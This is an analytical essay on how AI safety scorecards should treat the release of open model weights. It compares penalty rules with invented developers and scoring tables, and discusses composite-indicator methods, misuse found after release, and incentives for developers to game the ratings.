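Companies can make very different release decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues note that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. They acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. Nobody could tell whether it was, because the two companies had not published results from the same test.

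A rater will notice this problem when similar models fall on opposite sides of the line depending on who tested them. The best remedy is to use the same tests for every developer. Until such tests exist, the rater should use the highest valid result, because an attacker needs only one method that works, and a low result may mean only that the tester didn't find it. The rater should still check high results for errors, such as a test whose answers were in the training data. If nobody can tell which result is right, the rater should publish both and call the deduction provisional.

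### Dangers that emerge after release

Eight months after Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, Thorn and the Stanford researchers reported how offenders were using it. Raters who scored the release in its first month might have deducted nothing. Reports of misuse are one warning, but a new tool or training method can also push an older model above the capability threshold before anyone reports harm. Raters should therefore retest the strongest older open models for each edition of the scorecard.

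When a model turns out to be more dangerous than it seemed, the rater should correct the risk score immediately and judge the developer's conduct separately. If a test available at the time would have found the danger, the developer should lose marks for missing it. If not, the rater can grade how the developer responds. DeepSeek's policy, for example, commits it to watching for public reports and research about models it has released. A developer can also warn users, publish a safer version and stop distributing the old one.

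A developer that finds such a danger itself and reports it promptly should lose fewer marks than one that waits for outsiders to find it. If both lost the same number, companies would have a good reason to stop examining their models once the weights were public.

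## Testing the four rules on the same developers

The four developers below are imaginary because real companies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a rule about open weights. Their starting scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, cover everything except how they distribute their models.

| Invented developer | Weights | Description | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closed | Tests its model well | 2.6 |
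| B | Published | Documents its model well; the model is below the danger level | 1.8 |
| C | Published | Documents its model well; the model is above the danger level | 1.8 |
| D | Closed | Barely tests its model | 1.4 |

The next table compares four rules: a flat penalty of 0.5, a threshold penalty of 1.0, no penalty, and a threshold penalty of 1.0 with a credit of 0.3 for openness.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
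|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | A, D, then B and C tied |
| Threshold penalty | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | A, B, D, C |
| No penalty | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | A, then B and C tied, D |
| Threshold penalty with credit | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | A, B, D, C |

A comes first under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only the order of the other three developers. The flat penalty ranks B, which published a harmless model and documented it well, below D, which hardly tested its model. Without a penalty, C scores as well as B even though it published a dangerous model. The two threshold rules rank the developers in the same order, and the credit changes only the gaps between their scores.

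### How large a penalty changes the order

B starts 0.4 ahead of D, so any flat penalty above 0.4 puts B below D. A threshold penalty above 0.4 likewise puts C below D. If C also gets the 0.3 credit, the threshold penalty has to exceed 0.7 to have the same effect. If the rater withholds the credit from dangerous models, a threshold penalty above 0.4 is again enough. B would overtake A only if the credit for openness were more than 0.8.

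These figures assume that the starting scores are exact. If each could be off by 0.2 in either direction, B's real lead over D could be anything from 0 to 0.8, so a flat penalty of 0.5 may or may not reverse their order. The threshold penalty of 1.0 puts C below D even if C's real lead is 0.8. With the credit, the threshold penalty would have to exceed 1.1 to guarantee that order.

A penalty of 0.5 is large for a real scorecard. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index, the median gap between neighboring companies was about 0.25. Taking 0.5 from the three companies that published the weights of their flagship models, on top of anything the reviewers had already deducted, would move Z.ai from fifth place to seventh, behind Alibaba and xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral scored below 0.5, so both would fall to 0. A deduction of 1.0 would also bring Z.ai down to 0, leaving all three with the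 same overall score. A scorecard with many low scores should therefore print the deduction separately, because readers could not otherwise tell how large it was.

### What good scores elsewhere can make up for

Statisticians call a score that combines several measures a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a widely used guide by the OECD and the European Commission's research center, describes weights as "essentially value judgements". It also points out that a weight in an average works as an exchange rate, although people usually think of it as a measure of importance. According to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), the ratio of two weights gives the rate at which one item can substitute for the other.

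A rater can check whether a penalty is reasonable by converting it into points in a single domain. When six domains are weighted equally, the flat penalty of 0.5 points overall equals 3.0 points in one domain. A rater who adopts it is therefore treating the release of any weights, however weak the model, as equivalent to falling from a B to an F in governance. A rater who finds that excessive could choose a smaller penalty. The threshold penalty of 1.0 equals 6.0 points in one domain, which is more than a domain contains, so the rater has to subtract it from the overall score.

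Even a penalty of 1.0 may be too small for a developer that does everything else well. If a fifth developer, E, had a starting score of 3.7 and published a dangerous model, its score would fall to 2.7. E would rank above A because its good documentation and governance would make up for the release.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, distinguish between full compensation, partial compensation and none. The table shows one method of each kind, for two imaginary developers scored separately on release decisions and on everything else.

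| Method | Compensation | 2.0 on both | 0.4 on release, 3.6 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Full | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | Partial | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Lower of the two scores | None | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The method also affects what a developer will try to improve. The OECD notes that under geometric averaging, raising a low score helps more than raising a high one, so the second developer would have a good reason to work on its release decisions. One drawback is that a single 0 reduces the geometric mean to 0, and real safety scorecards contain many zeros.

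Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend giving the lowest score to anyone who fails a limit that nothing should offset, but keeping them in the ranking. Excluding them would prevent comparison and could tempt others to fail on purpose. Applied strictly, this would give both C and E a 0, however far their models were above the danger level, and neither could raise its score by improving the rest of its work.

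A cap is less drastic. If no developer that publishes a dangerous model can score above 1.3 (a D+ in the AI Safety Index), C and E both get 1.3 and rank just below D. Developers that start below 1.3 keep their scores, so the rater might combine the cap with a deduction. With a cap, a small difference between two test results could also lower E's score by 2.4 points, so a cap suits clearly dangerous models better than borderline ones.

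The choice of method often matters less than this suggests. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten fictitious countries by the ordinary average and 16 other methods, 13 of the others gave nearly the same order as the average. The countries that moved most were two built to be excellent in one respect and terrible in another. C and E have similar profiles, so anyone scoring open-weight developers should check whether the method changes their ranking. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, found that its choice of weights and averaging method mattered mainly for a few countries, particularly those in the middle of the table.

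### If the rater cannot tell B from C

The threshold rules work only if somebody can measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose nobody can, and a fully informed rater would put B above D and C below it. A rater without that measurement has to treat B and C alike, and both remaining options rank only one of them correctly. A flat penalty of 0.5 puts B too low, and no penalty puts C too high.

Whether a flat penalty is the better choice depends on the share of published models that are dangerous and on how bad it is to rank a dangerous developer too high compared with ranking a safe one too low. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the flat penalty is better when more than half of the models are dangerous. If ranking a dangerous developer too high is four times as bad, the flat penalty is better above 20%, and if it is nine times as bad, above 10%. In general, if it is k times as bad, the break-even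 share is 1 ÷ (k + 1).

The rater usually has a test, but it is unreliable. In an example with 100 published models, the test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models and misses a share m of the dangerous ones. Each harmless model ranked too low counts as 1 point, and each dangerous model ranked too high counts as 4.

| Dangerous models | Cost of flat penalty | Cost of threshold penalty | Flat penalty is better if the test misses |
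|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 80 | 8 + 80m | More than 90% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 5 + 200m | More than 22.5% |

With 20 dangerous models, even a poor test is better than none, although a test that makes only one attempt at an attack with a one-in-ten chance of success would do just as well as no test. With 50 dangerous models, the threshold penalty is worth using only if the test is fairly good.

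Probably fewer than half of all published models are dangerous, since most are small or well behind the best. The share could be much higher among models that match or exceed the best open model and haven't been properly tested. The case for a flat penalty is therefore strongest for that group, which a rater can identify without measuring how dangerous the models are.

### If B's model proves dangerous a year later

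Suppose we learn between two annual editions of the scorecard that B's model is dangerous and that its release should have had a risk score of 0.8 from the start.

| Rule | First edition | Second edition | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Threshold penalty | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 |
| No penalty | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 |

The flat and threshold penalties have the same total error over two editions, but the threshold penalty is correct after that. The flat penalty is more accurate overall only if the danger stays hidden for more than half of the editions that cover the model.

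This calculation covers only models that turn out to be dangerous. For a model that stays harmless, the flat penalty is wrong by 0.5 in every edition. If a rater thinks 10% of models that pass today's tests will later prove dangerous, a deduction of 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1 would reflect that risk and leave B at 1.7. That share would have to exceed 40% to justify ranking B below D.

A better argument for a flat penalty is that it applies when the developer is deciding whether to publish, whereas a correction a year later does nothing about the copies people have already downloaded. This matters most if companies care much more about their current grade than about their grade in a later edition.

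### What a developer gains by changing its behavior

Companies seem to pay some attention to these grades. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though he has an interest in thinking so. Commercial reasons probably matter more. When Meta returned to publishing weights in August 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that the company wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and have a political argument for government support. A score is more likely to influence an undecided company.

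da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that once people treat an index as a target, the cheapest way to raise it is to improve whatever is easiest to improve. The table shows what B and C could gain from three cheap changes under each rule.

| Change | Flat penalty | Threshold penalty | No penalty | Threshold penalty with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B closes its weights | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C closes its weights | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.7 |
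| C holds back its flagship but publishes another dangerous model, and the penalty covers only flagships | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| C skips its danger tests, and the rater assumes that an untested model is safe | −0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | +0.33 |

The credit column is calculated as if the whole 0.3 depends on public weights and C keeps it in the last two rows. If most of the credit is for documentation, a developer loses less of it by closing the weights.

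#### Closing the weights

Under a flat penalty, Developer B gains 0.5 by closing its weights, even though its model was harmless and outside researchers lose access to it. To gain the same 0.5 through better governance, Developer B would have to raise its governance grade from F to B, which takes far more work. The flat penalty therefore gives Developer B a reason to close its weights instead of improving its governance, which would be more useful.

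C's gain under the threshold penalty is more reasonable, because closing a dangerous model can reduce the risk. The size of the reduction depends on how well C guards its service, so a rater could give back, say, 0.3 for closing the weights and the other 0.7 once C shows that its safeguards work.

#### Holding back only the flagship

Meta's recent releases show how easily a company can meet a rule that covers only flagship models. In August, Meta published its Glimmer models, which it had distilled from the closed Muse Spark, according to Fortune. On October 15, it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reported that Meta by then had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it planned to keep proprietary.

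If the Future of Life Institute treats Muse Wonder as the flagship next time, it could again list Meta's frontier weights as protected, even though anyone can now download a newer version of the model it assessed in the summer. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) reports that the release came with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so users can easily train the model further.

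None of this shows that Meta was trying to improve its grade, or that the release was dangerous. But Meta had found that the original Muse Spark, without safeguards, reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A rater would need to know how version 1.2 does on the same test, and a rule about flagships gives nobody a reason to check. A threshold penalty should apply to the most dangerous model a company has published, even if it keeps other models closed.

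#### Skipping the tests

If the rater treats untested models as safe, C can avoid the threshold penalty of 1.0 by not testing for the danger. It then loses whatever credit the scorecard gives for testing. With six equally weighted domains, even falling from an A to an F in the whole risk assessment domain lowers the average by only 4.0 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. C's score is therefore at least 0.33 higher than if it had tested and found the danger.

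Outsiders might find the danger anyway, and C would then lose the 1.0 as well as the marks for testing. Skipping the tests still gives C a higher score on average if the chance of outsiders finding the danger is below about 33%. If C's model is close to the best open model or better, a provisional deduction of more than 0.33 would remove the advantage of skipping the tests, even if outsiders never looked.

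Raters should be just as careful about estimating missing data. The OECD explains that data are sometimes missing because of what they would have shown, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. No statistical test can detect this. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a similar reason not to publish results, so giving it the average result of the companies that did publish would probably overstate its safety.

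### A checklist for auditing a rubric

The OECD advises index builders to vary the indicators, their weights and the averaging method to see how much the results change. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues also recommend comparing a balanced profile with a lopsided one, and publishing every threshold along with the result when that threshold is removed. The following checks apply this advice to the release of model weights.

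1. Find out whether the score measures conduct, risk or both, and whether the penalty fits that purpose.
2. Check which models the penalty covers. It should include every published model that could be dangerous, even if the developer has a better one.
3. List every indicator that a release can raise or lower, and add up the effects to catch double counting.
4. Convert the penalty into grades in a single domain, and decide whether the release is really as bad as losing those grades.
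5. Score an otherwise excellent developer that publishes a dangerous model. If it still ranks near the top, consider a cap.
6. Recalculate the ranking with no penalty, half the penalty and twice the penalty, with and without any credit for openness. Publish the range of places each developer could occupy. If the ranges are wide, show the domain scores next to the ranking.
7. Work out what a developer would gain by closing its weights, holding back only its flagship or skipping its tests. Change the rubric if its score would rise without any reduction in risk.
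8. Check what happens when evidence is missing, and whether a developer with bad results would do better to hide them.
9. Make sure the rater can change a score when later evidence shows that a model was more or less dangerous than it seemed.
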